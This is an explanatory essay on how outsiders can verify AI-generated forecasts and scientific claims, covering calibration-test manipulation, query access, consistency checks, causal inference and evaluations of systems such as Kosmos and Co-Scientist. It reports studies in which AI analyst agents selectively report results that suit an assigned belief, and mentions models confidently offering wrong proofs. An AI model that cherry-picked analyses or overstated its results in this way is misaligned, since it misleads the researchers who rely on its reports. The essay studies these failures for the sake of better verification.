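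3. The minimax theorem covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Whatever average result a player can secure by responding to any random strategy the opponent announces, the player can also secure by committing to a random strategy first.
4. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that achieves a low expected score against every possible sequence of weather. Following it requires a record of past forecasts and past weather, but no meteorology.

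More detailed tests can expose a forecast that passes simpler calibration tests. Suppose the weather alternates between two rainy days and two dry ones. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated overall, and on odd and even days separately, but it fails on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Foster and Vohra report that a randomized forecasting method can eventually pass every test of this kind that a computer could carry out, simultaneously.

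These methods adjust to each day's outcome, so they don't work if a developer has to submit all its forecasts before any outcome is known. No fixed batch of forecasts can be calibrated both if every event happens and if none does. But a well-informed forecaster can also fail a batch test when the outcomes are strongly correlated. If 100 projects all depend on the same coin toss, 50% is the right forecast for each of them, yet either all or none will succeed.

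### Sandroni's generalisation

Even a cleverer test than calibration cannot reliably catch an ignorant forecaster if it meets two reasonable conditions, as Sandroni (2003) showed in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*. The test must reach a verdict after a finite number of outcomes, and it must give anyone who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are, a high probability of passing (say 95%). For every such test, someone who knows the test but nothing about the events has a random strategy that passes with at least 95% probability on every sequence of outcomes.

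The proof uses a similar game, but this time Nature picks a probability distribution for the whole sequence, and the forecaster wins by passing the test. Nature could choose among several distributions at random, but that is equivalent to picking a single distribution that combines them. If Nature announced this distribution, the forecaster could pass by forecasting from it, because the test must pass forecasts made from the true distribution. A version of the minimax theorem then guarantees that the forecaster has a random strategy that passes without the announcement.

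According to Foster and Vohra's survey, keeping a test secret doesn't prevent an ignorant expert from manipulating it. A secret test amounts to a random choice among possible tests, and if each of those passes an expert who reports the true probabilities, so does the random choice. Shmaya proved that an ignorant expert can manipulate essentially any test that compares only the published forecasts with the outcomes, even with unlimited data.

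The condition that a test must pass forecasts that give the true probabilities matters here. Suppose a checker requires a Brier score below 0.20. On fair coin tosses, an expert who correctly says 50% every time scores 0.25 and fails, and an ignorant forecaster can expect to fail too. A checker who only wants useful forecasts may accept that, but a failure no longer shows that the forecasts were wrong, since the events may have been unpredictable.

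### Computing limits and rival forecasters

The theorem guarantees that a strategy for gaming a test exists, but finding it may take too much computing. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) constructs a very fast test and a process for generating outcomes such that anyone who fools the test without knowing the future must be able to solve extremely hard problems. The forecaster plays the prover in an interactive proof, which lets a weak checker question a powerful machine. This protection does not extend to the usual calibration tests, which fast methods can game.

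Comparing two forecasters is a more practical solution. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) proves that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, to any desired precision and within a fixed time.

The basic tool is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one expert gives rain an 80% chance every day and another gives it 60%. Each rainy day multiplies the odds in favour of the first expert by 80/60, and each dry day multiplies them by 20/40. If the true rate is 80%, the odds will typically reach 20 to 1 after about 33 days.

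A rival can't reliably beat an expert who knows the true probabilities. If the true chance of rain is *q* and the rival says *r*, rain multiplies the rival's odds by *r*/*q* and a dry day multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*). The average multiplier is *q* × *r*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), which equals 1. The rival's odds therefore don't grow on average, whatever the rival's strategy, and the probability that they ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20.

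Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain why the impossibility result doesn't apply. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the chance of rain will be 90% or 10% every day. A lone forecaster who starts at 50% and learns from the weather is forecasting correctly given what anyone could know. But if another expert knows how the coin landed and says 90% from the first day, the first forecaster's ignorance becomes visible.

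Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check whether each expert is calibrated on days when the others made particular forecasts. For example, if one expert forecasts a 70% chance of rain on days when another forecasts 40%, the frequency of rain on those days can't match both. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do.

Outsiders can run such comparisons on a closed model by collecting its forecasts alongside those of people or open models, though the better of two forecasters may still be poor.

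### How access strengthens a test

Many scientific predictions concern individuals, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years, and no individual's survival can be repeated. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, suggest a standard for such predictions. They imagine a medical board that receives patient files. In some files the outcome is what really happened. In others a computer has simulated it by tossing a weighted coin, using the predicted probability. The predictor passes if no test in a given collection can tell the two kinds of file apart. More precisely, for every test *A* in the collection,

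|Pr[*A* accepts a real file] − Pr[*A* accepts a simulated file]| ≤ ε

where ε is a small allowance. Suppose half the patients smoke, all the smokers die, all the non-smokers survive, and the predictor gives everyone a 50% chance. A test that accepts files of surviving smokers accepts none of the real files and a quarter of the simulated ones, so the predictor fails. If nothing in the files allowed any feasible test to tell the two groups apart, saying 50% for everyone would pass, even if each patient's fate was already fixed.

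Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access:

- **No access.** The board sees each patient's file and an outcome, but not the prediction.
- **Sample access.** The board also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample.
- **Oracle access.** The board can ask for predictions about any other patient, including invented ones.
- **Code access.** The board can also read the program.

A board can catch more errors if it sees the predictions as well as the outcomes. Suppose a predictor arbitrarily gives half of all female patients a 90% chance of survival and the other half 10%, when the true chance is 50% for each. The average prediction is right, so a board that sees only outcomes may not notice the error. A board that also sees the predictions will find that only half of the patients with a 90% forecast survived. Passing all feasible tests that use both predictions and outcomes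 is roughly equivalent to being calibrated within every subgroup that such tests can identify.

Oracle access, or query access, makes much stronger tests possible. With sample access, some predictor only moderately larger than the tests can always pass them, however complicated the real process is. Dwork and colleagues prove that with oracle access, there are fast tests that a predictor can pass only by doing far more computing than the tests do. Their proof assumes that certain counting problems are as hard as experts believe.

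As a simplified example, suppose a predictor counts the groups of ten people in a network who all know one another, which takes much longer than counting groups of nine. Every group of ten that includes Alice consists of her and nine of her acquaintances who all know one another. An auditor can therefore check the count by asking the predictor to count such groups of nine among each person's acquaintances, then adding up the answers and dividing by ten, because each group of ten is counted once for each member. The auditor can check the answers for nine against those for eight in the same way, and so on down to groups small enough to count directly. Published predictions are unlikely to include these smaller counts.

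Dwork and colleagues present this as a scientific reason to let auditors query risk-prediction tools instead of giving them only past predictions. The proof relies on an artificial process, so it doesn't establish how much queries would help with a real medical model. Even when auditors have the code, a predictor can pass every feasible test and still give probabilities far from the true ones.

### Consistency checks

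Querying a model can also reveal errors when no outcome is available. If a model gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 and a 9% chance that they will halve by 2035, a checker can establish today that at least one answer is wrong, because anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses three checks. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and so must those of any complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes. An event must also be at least as probable as any narrower version of it. For example, the probability that a candidate wins by at least 1% of the vote can't be lower than the probability that the candidate wins by at least 5%.

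*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how inconsistent a model's forecasts are by arbitrage, the profit a trader could make from them without risk. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an event happening and 60% to it not happening, and these forecasts are used as prices for bets. A trader can sell two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the event happens and the other paying a dollar if it doesn't. The trader receives $1.20, pays out $1 whether or not the event happens, and keeps 20 cents.

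Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with a search tool and found many violations. Its squared error on pairs of opposite questions was 0.047. If this is the average squared distance between the pair's sum and 1, the typical gap was about 22 percentage points. A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that AI agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes misapply probability. Newer systems may well do better than GPT-5.1, but assuming so without testing them would be unwise.

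Passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy, because forecasts calculated correctly from a false theory will never contradict each other. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of removing contradictions. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed all of them but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Using another language model without special training also removed all of them but worsened the score by 4.0%. Their own method, which trains a small model to read the reasoning behind each forecast, reduced violations by 82% to 90% and improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

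These results also show why checkers need query access to the model. A developer can remove contradictions from a list of forecasts before publishing it, which makes the list look better but not necessarily more accurate. Outsiders who have only the list can check only the relationships that appear in it. With query access, they can write new questions after seeing an answer and ask each in a separate session, so that the model can't adjust its answers to match earlier ones.

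### AI forecasters against people

Forecasting tournaments test closed systems on events that haven't happened yet. Developers submit only their answers, as teams do in the protein-structure contest CASP. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The professionals led every time, though in one quarter their lead was small enough to be luck. As of May 2026, they still led every individual AI system on the platform's leaderboard.

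Since then, AI systems have reached the top of some rankings. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written before that win, cautions that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

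"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi AI, the test gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap as large as the observed one would be unsurprising if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The same data could also be compatible with a modest lead for either side. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest here because its business is human superforecasting, but the institute lists the same weakness among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

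About half of ForecastBench's score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. Forecasters receive the current market price, so a system could do well by copying it. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly done better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market would appear to beat it at the 5% level. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat the price either, so these questions may be a poor way to compare forecasters' insight.

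Trading profits have a similar problem, because people rarely hear about the traders who lost money. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

AI systems that forecast well on ordinary questions may do less well on conditional ones, such as how likely a patient is to recover if a trial uses a higher dose. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Conditional questions also take longer to score, because a checker has to discard every forecast whose condition never comes true.

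### Scientist AI

These methods would matter a great deal for the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, by generating theories about the world and reporting how probable different hypotheses are. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it for research, including research on building more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

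Outsiders could score the system's probabilities for hypotheses that laboratories can test, as they would any other forecaster's. If it gave each of 120 compounds a 70% chance of blocking an enzyme, chemists could test them all and distinguish a true rate of 70% from 80% fairly reliably. Broader theories are harder to score because there may be no single experiment that would settle them. Checkers would have to score the predictions that follow from each theory, and could still disagree about how strongly the results count for or against the theory.

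Checkers could look for contradictions in a system's probabilities even before an experiment is run. Suppose the system assigns a hypothesis a 30% chance of being true and a planned experiment equal chances of a positive or negative result. It also assigns the hypothesis an 80% chance if the result is positive and a 20% chance if it is negative. Those last two figures average to 50%, not 30%, so the answers can't all be right. This check takes only four questions, but it requires query access to the system.

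The guardrail would be much harder to check. Suppose it blocks every action to which it assigns more than a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. Nobody will see what the blocked actions would have done, so outcomes can't show whether it blocks too much. Checking the actions it allows takes a lot of data, and a single failure could be the disaster that the guardrail was meant to prevent. Even if the allowed actions were independent, about 3,000 would have to pass without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that their average risk was below 0.1%. A limit of one in a million would require about three million.

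Bengio and colleagues also want to stop the system from influencing the world through its answers. One proposal is to restrict it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody acted on the answer. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a bank will fail if nobody acts on the forecast. If customers read the forecast and withdraw their money, the bank's failure doesn't show whether 70% was right. A checker could keep the forecast sealed until the outcome is known, but then nobody could use it to save the bank.

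## Causal claims and the limits of testing them

Checkers can score a forecast once they see what happened. A causal claim is harder to check because it also concerns what would have happened otherwise. For example, an AI-generated claim that a drug cured a patient implies that the patient would not have recovered without the drug, which nobody can observe.

An experiment can settle some causal claims, such as whether a drug reduces scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue, because researchers can treat some samples and leave others untreated. Other claims would require experiments that are impossible or unethical, such as making randomly chosen people smoke for 30 years or assigning immigrants to countries at random to see how support for the welfare state changes. No experiment can settle what would have happened to one person if they had been treated differently, because nobody can both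 treat and not treat the same person at the same time.

### Two explanations for one table

Suppose an AI model analyses the health records of 1,000 people and finds that people with low levels of a blood protein are more likely to have scarring in the heart:

| | Scarring | No scarring |
|---|---|---|
| Low protein | 410 | 90 |
| High protein | 90 | 410 |

The data fit the model's conclusion that the protein protects the heart. Exactly this table would result if half of all people had low levels of the protein by chance, and low levels raised the risk of scarring from 18% to 82%.

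A common cause can produce the same table. Suppose half the people have a chronic inflammation that nobody recorded. Of those who have it, 90% have low protein and 90% have scarring. Among the rest, both rates are 10%. The protein has no effect on scarring, so the two are unrelated within each group. Low protein and scarring then occur together in 405 people with inflammation (81% of 500) and 5 people without it (1% of 500). The total of 410 matches the table, as do the other three cells.

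The two explanations predict different scarring rates if doctors could give everyone high protein levels from the start. The rate would be 18% if the protein protects the heart, but still 50% if inflammation is responsible. Collecting more records wouldn't show which explanation is right, because records from a million people would give the same percentages. A randomised experiment would help because inflammation would be about equally common in the treated and untreated groups, so only an effect of the protein could make their scarring rates differ by much.

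### Identification and Pearl's three levels

A causal effect is identified if the assumptions and unlimited data of the kind available would leave only one possible value for it. If protein levels and scarring have no common cause, and scarring doesn't lower protein levels, the effect in the example is identified and equals 64 percentage points. Without those assumptions it isn't identified, because an effect of zero fits the table equally well.

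If researchers recorded inflammation, they could make the weaker assumption that there is no other common cause. They could then compare people with the same inflammation status. The scarring rate would be the same at both protein levels, so the effect is zero.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels:

1. Association: how common is scarring among people who have high protein levels?
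2. Intervention: how common would scarring be if doctors gave everyone high levels?
3. Counterfactuals: would this particular person, who has low levels and scarring, have avoided the scarring with high levels?

Data from one level generally don't determine the answers at a higher one. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard made this precise in the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, there is another that matches it on everything at the lower level but differs on some question at the higher level. Additional assumptions can make the higher-level answers possible to determine, but the lower-level data can't show that those assumptions are true.

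### What a trial leaves open

Even a perfect experiment has this limitation. Suppose that in a huge randomised trial, 50% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it. The average effect is zero, but that could come about in very different ways:

| Type of patient | Drug does nothing | Drug helps half and harms half |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
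| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Never recovers | 50% | 0% |

Both columns give the same trial result. The trial shows that *a* + *h* = 50% and *a* + *d* = 50%, where *a* is the share of patients who recover either way, *h* is the share who recover only with the drug, and *d* is the share who recover only without it. So the share helped equals the share harmed, and both can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. A larger trial would measure the two recovery rates more precisely but would not narrow this range.

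Data from outside a trial can sometimes show what fraction of patients a drug helps when the trial alone cannot. Suppose that 50% of patients recover in each arm of a trial, one given the drug and the other not. Outside the trial, half of similar patients choose the drug, half decline it, and everyone recovers. Those who choose the drug already account for the 50% who recover with it in the trial, so those who decline it would not have recovered with it. By the same reasoning, those who choose the drug would not have recovered without it. The drug therefore helps exactly the half of patients who choose it. This argument assumes that the patients in the trial resemble those outside it, and that choosing a drug doesn't change how well it works.

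Researchers can also give patients the drug in one month and withhold it in the next. This works for a stable condition such as chronic pain, if the drug's effects have worn off by the second month. It cannot establish what would have happened to someone who has already recovered from an infection or died of it.

### Partial tests

When an experiment isn't feasible, outsiders can still test some consequences of a causal claim, usually without the AI model that made it.

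The simplest test is to check the data for independences that the claim implies. If inflammation fully explains the link between protein and scarring, the two must be unrelated among people with the same inflammation status. If scarring clearly differs with protein level among those people, the explanation is wrong. Finding no difference would not confirm it, because other causal explanations imply the same independence. For example, low protein might cause the inflammation, which then causes the scarring, in which case raising the protein would help after all. If a dataset contains only the protein and scarring, neither explanation implies a testable independence.

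A negative control is an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect. If a new drug appears to reduce heart attacks in the year before patients started taking it, the patients who took it were probably healthier to begin with. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents reanalyse published management studies. For one study, the agents tried 192 versions of the analysis, and 91 supported the published conclusion. Only one of those 91 also passed a placebo test, a similar check that looks for an effect in data where there should be none. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a hidden common cause may affect the real outcome but not the control.

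An instrument is something that changes the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through it. Genetic variants are often used as instruments because people inherit them largely at random, and this method is called Mendelian randomisation. Suppose carriers of a variant have 2 more units of the protein than non-carriers and a scarring rate 6 percentage points lower. Dividing 6 by 2 suggests that each unit reduces the scarring rate by 3 points. If the same calculation for a second variant gives 10 points per unit, then at least one of the variants is a bad instrument or the effect is not constant. Even if the two estimates agree, both variants may affect the heart by some other route.

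Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning about smoking in 1959. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and smoking is harmless, then some hidden cause of cancer must be at least nine times as common among smokers. In the protein example, people with low levels of the protein have about 4.6 times the risk of scarring. To explain this, a hidden factor linked equally strongly to both would have to be at least 8.6 times as common among people with low levels and multiply the risk of scarring at least 8.6-fold. The analysis rules out a weaker factor of this kind as the full explanation, but not a stronger one. The inflammation in the example is just strong enough, since both of its ratios are nine.

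### How accurate are Kosmos's interpretations?

Kosmos is an AI system from Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports on its findings. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists grade 102 statements from three reports without showing them the code or papers behind each statement. The scientists judged 85.5% of the statements about data analysis accurate, 82.1% of those about the literature, and only 57.9% of those that combined or interpreted the evidence. These percentages imply that 11 of 19 interpretive statements were accurate, so the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four fifths.

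Causal explanations probably fall mostly into this last group. Mitchener and colleagues think many of the errors occur because Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The evaluators also noted that its claims tend to be too strong.

Kosmos proposed an explanation for why certain neurons are vulnerable in old age. In data from mice, it found that these neurons make less of the proteins that keep a chemical "eat me" signal off the cell surface, and that immune cells in the brain become more active in clearing away other cells. It proposed that the exposed signal causes the immune cells to remove the neurons. The researchers saw the same two trends in a second set of mouse data and a similar pattern in people with early Alzheimer's disease. This is good evidence that the trends are real, but ageing or disease could produce both trends separately.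 Restoring the proteins in old mice would be a better test of the causal claim.

In another case, Kosmos used genetic variants as instruments and concluded that the protein SOD2 may reduce heart scarring. A human analysis estimated an effect of −0.26, close to Kosmos's −0.23. Each analysis found 32 significant proteins, and 31 were the same. But both used the same method and the same kind of data, and the researchers had told Kosmos which software packages to use. The agreement is evidence that Kosmos did the calculation correctly, but it doesn't test whether the variants affect the heart only through SOD2.

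Kosmos also proposed a mechanism, in which one variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches. The researchers found no predicted site at that position in current databases. This simple check undermined the mechanism but did not settle the main claim about SOD2. Laboratory tests were still under way when the paper came out.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology and supported one, that a gene called CDO1 strongly predicts differences in how gene activity responds to radiation. Prediction is on the first level of Pearl's causal hierarchy, association, so this result does not establish that changing CDO1 would change the response.

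### Laboratory tests of Google's AI co-scientist

Experiments give clearer answers. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini-based AI agents that propose and rank hypotheses. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked it how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to liver scarring. It suggested blocking three types of protein: HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. For comparison, one of the researchers chose two other targets from the literature.

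The team tested drugs against all five targets on tiny liver-like structures grown from human stem cells. The HDAC drug and all three BRD4 drugs blocked scarring at doses that weren't toxic. The DNMT1 drug was toxic and did not reduce scarring, and the drugs against the two human-chosen targets did not work either. These results are too little evidence to show that the AI chooses better targets. If both sources were equally good, the two successes would both fall among the AI's three targets 30% of the time.

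Because the researchers decided which samples received each drug, the results are strong evidence that the successful drugs reduce scarring in this system. The mechanism is less certain, since a drug can affect proteins other than its target. The case for BRD4 is somewhat stronger than the case for HDAC, because three different drugs against BRD4 worked and the team tested only one HDAC drug. The successful drugs may still not help patients. Guan and colleagues note that many treatments for liver scarring looked promising in earlier tests and then failed in clinical trials.

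Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe two other laboratory checks. Drugs and drug combinations that the system suggested for a type of leukaemia killed cancer cells in the laboratory. The system also proposed how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its proposal matched experimental results that another group had not yet published. Experts helped guide the system and select its suggestions in these projects, so the successes don't measure what share of its hypotheses are right. But the experiments check only the system's outputs, so a laboratory could repeat them without access to Gemini.

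### Many analysts, one dataset

When nobody can run an experiment, the conclusion may depend on who analyses the data. In one study, 29 teams of researchers used the same records to examine whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

AI analysts disagree in the same way. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that a model can produce different outputs for the same prompt and settings. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, and 3,303 of the runs passed an AI audit of their methods. One question was whether people who watch more television news have political views that fit their stated ideology more closely. Even among the runs that passed the audit, some estimates of this relationship were positive and others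 negative.

The instructions also affected the answers. Analysts that were encouraged to search for supporting evidence, even by dubious methods, supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a much smaller difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that assigning an agent a belief can be enough to change the result it reports. They gave agents opposing views on questions such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and reported one. The two sides' results were nearly identical at first but diverged as the search went on, and the agents then tended to report models that suited their assigned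 beliefs. The search was longer than in the study by Bertran and colleagues, which may explain why beliefs mattered more here.

Two of the agents found essentially the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as an effect of immigration, while the pro-immigration agent treated other differences between countries as the likely cause and adjusted for them. This is the same disagreement as in the protein example, and the association alone could not show which agent was right.

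Readers would have had trouble spotting the selective search. An AI reviewer that saw a summary of each analysis found no major errors in 86% of them. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and a majority of reviewers passed 78% of those. Miao and colleagues therefore propose an "m-value", the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A low value is a warning that the authors may have picked an unusual analysis. A high value doesn't show that the causal claim is right, since every analysis may have missed the same common cause. In the protein example, any competent analyst without data on inflammation would find the same strong association.

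### Rerunning the code

Publishing the data and code lets outsiders check that a result follows from the stated calculation. Gao and Xiao reproduced the original estimates in all ten of the published studies they examined. They then had AI agents list other reasonable ways to do each analysis and run them, at a median cost of $56 per study. For two of the ten studies, no alternative produced an effect that was in the same direction as the published one and statistically significant under the test the agents considered appropriate. Researchers may disagree with the agents about which alternatives are reasonable, and Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automated verdicts.

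AI agents can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct calculations. In *NIBench*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked two models to assess 36 claims from published Alzheimer's studies, using the same type of patient data as the studies. The code from all 18 runs reproduced the reported numbers, but only 73.1% of each model's conclusions matched those of experts. In one case, 6 of 36 people with two early signs of the disease developed dementia, compared with 2 of more than 340 people without them. GPT-6 Astra rated the evidence for a higher risk inconclusive in all three of its runs, although its own confidence interval excluded equal risks.

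Rerunning code can't reveal a false causal assumption, because the code usually gives the same output whether the assumption is true or false. A script for the protein example would output a 64-point difference whether or not inflammation was responsible. The claim is that the protein prevents scarring, but outsiders can only test the calculation of the difference.

Formal proof can make the assumptions easier to find, but it doesn't remove this problem. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents answer simple scientific questions, such as how quickly a cup of coffee cools, and prove in Lean that each answer followed from listed assumptions. A person typically had to read about 30 lines of assumptions and conclusions, while Lean checked about 300 lines of proof. For a causal claim, one assumption might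 be that protein levels and scarring have no common cause. Lean could check what follows from that assumption, but only further evidence about people could show whether it is true.

Access to the model's weights would not supply that evidence either. The same health records could arise in a world where the protein protects the heart and in one where inflammation explains everything. A model trained only on those records could have the same weights in both worlds and would give the same answer, so no one could tell which world they were in by inspecting it. Inspection might show that the model had relied on something else, such as an unpublished trial in its training data. Outsiders would then need the trial's results, which the developer could publish without releasing the model.

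## Whether a closed model weakens the check

Whether a protein prevents heart scarring depends on people's bodies, so inspecting a model's weights can't answer the question. This reasoning extends to a general argument that outsiders lose nothing when a developer keeps a model closed:

1. Whether a claim is true does not depend on who or what produced it.
2. The developer publishes the output in full.
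3. Outsiders can afford a check that rarely accepts wrong results.
4. Access to the model therefore adds nothing.

The argument works for the rule that multiplies 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Anyone can check the rule by expanding the brackets, and the algebra would be the same if a student had guessed it. Many other results don't meet all three conditions, and some disputes about AI results are about the model, not the result.

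### Discovery and justification

Since at least Hans Reichenbach in 1938, philosophers of science have separated how people arrive at an idea (the context of discovery) from the reasons for accepting it (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream made no difference to other chemists, who accepted the ring because it explained their experiments.

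Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, applies this distinction to neural networks. He calls a network opaque if people can't work out which rules connect its inputs to its outputs. A network can be opaque even when its weights are public, because nobody can work out the rules from billions of numbers. Duede argues that opacity does no harm if scientists use the network only to decide what to investigate and then justify their findings another way.

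One example concerns mathematical knots. Researchers suspected a link between certain geometric properties of a knot and an algebraic property, its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. They then found that three geometric quantities affected the predictions most. Mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture, constructed knots that violated it, and revised it. Their proof of the revised version does not rely on the network.

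Duede's other example is a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow large earthquakes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers found that three physical quantities, which geophysicists had not considered relevant, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede says the improved theory rests on physics and on its own forecasts. This example is less clear-cut than the knot example, because a quantity that explains the network's predictions need not explain the aftershocks, so geophysicists still have to test the theory against earthquakes.

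Duede accepts that opacity matters when the output is the finding, as in his example of protein folding. If nobody has measured a protein's structure, the main reason to believe the prediction is the model's record on other proteins. Outsiders therefore need a way to test the model, which scientists lacked when *Nature* published AlphaFold 3 without its code. Releasing the weights lets outsiders measure how often a network is wrong, even though the network remains as opaque as before.

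A claim's origin doesn't affect whether it is true, but it may affect a reader's evidence for it. A conclusive check makes the origin unnecessary as evidence, but most checks are not conclusive.

### When wrong results pass

Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and gets 10% of them right. A check passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. It accepts all 400 right answers and 180 of the 3,600 wrong ones, so 180 of the 580 accepted results, or 31%, are wrong. This share is much higher than 5% because wrong answers outnumbered right ones by nine to one before the check.

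More generally, if a share *s* of the model's answers are right and the check has a false-acceptance rate of *a*, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

(1 − *s*)*a* ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*]

The table gives this share for three models and three checks:

| Model's answers that are right | Check passes 5% of wrong answers | Check passes 0.1% | Check passes one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
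| 1% | 83% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 31% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

A reader using the 5% check needs to know how reliable the model is to judge how far to trust an accepted result. The model's reliability matters little with the one-in-a-million check, because at most about one accepted result in 10,000 is wrong for any of the three models.

Exact arithmetic and repeated runs of Freivalds' test belong in the last column. Formal theorems that Lean accepts also belong there, apart from bugs in the kernel, but checking that a theorem matches the author's claim does not. Referees' reports and X-ray patterns probably belong further to the left, although nobody has measured how many wrong AI-written proofs a typical referee would pass.

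Outsiders who can't measure the model's reliability can compensate by checking more. In the example with 4,000 problems, a second independent check that also passes 5% of wrong results would leave 9 wrong results among 409, or about 2%. A third would leave fewer than one. A journal that wants at most 1% of its accepted results to be wrong needs two independent referees per paper if half of the model's answers are right, but four if only 1% are. An editor who knows nothing about the model has to assume the lower figure and use two additional referees, which is one way to measure the effect of the missing access. The number is higher if referees tend to overlook the same errors.

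### Publishing the failures

This calculation helps assess the demand by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland that OpenAI publish the problems its model failed to solve. He told *Scientific American* that open science works this way, Infobae reports. When a result has a Lean proof, knowing about the failures barely changes how likely the theorem is to be true. The failures matter for results without a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the October release.

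A bare list of unsolved problems would be of limited use, because the check can't accept a wrong proof when the model admits failure. Suppose that in the example the model gave up on 3,200 of the 3,600 problems it couldn't solve and offered wrong proofs for the other 400. The check would then pass 20 wrong proofs instead of 180, and only about 5% of the accepted results would be wrong. Readers therefore need to know how often the model confidently offers a wrong proof. In First Proof's own tests in early 2026, AI models gave confident proofs for all ten of its problems, but only two were correct.

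The failed proofs would be more useful than the list. Outsiders could mix them with correct proofs, give the mixture to referees who don't know which are which, and count how many wrong ones pass. That would measure the false-acceptance rate, the other number the calculation requires. Sutherland's demand is therefore reasonable for the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, and it would be stronger if it explicitly included the failed proofs.

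Failures also affect what a success implies about the model. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances in August 2026 and said each cost under $2,000, Willison pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it tried 1,000 problems to get those ten solutions, each solution cost up to $200,000 rather than $2,000, though the proofs are just as correct.

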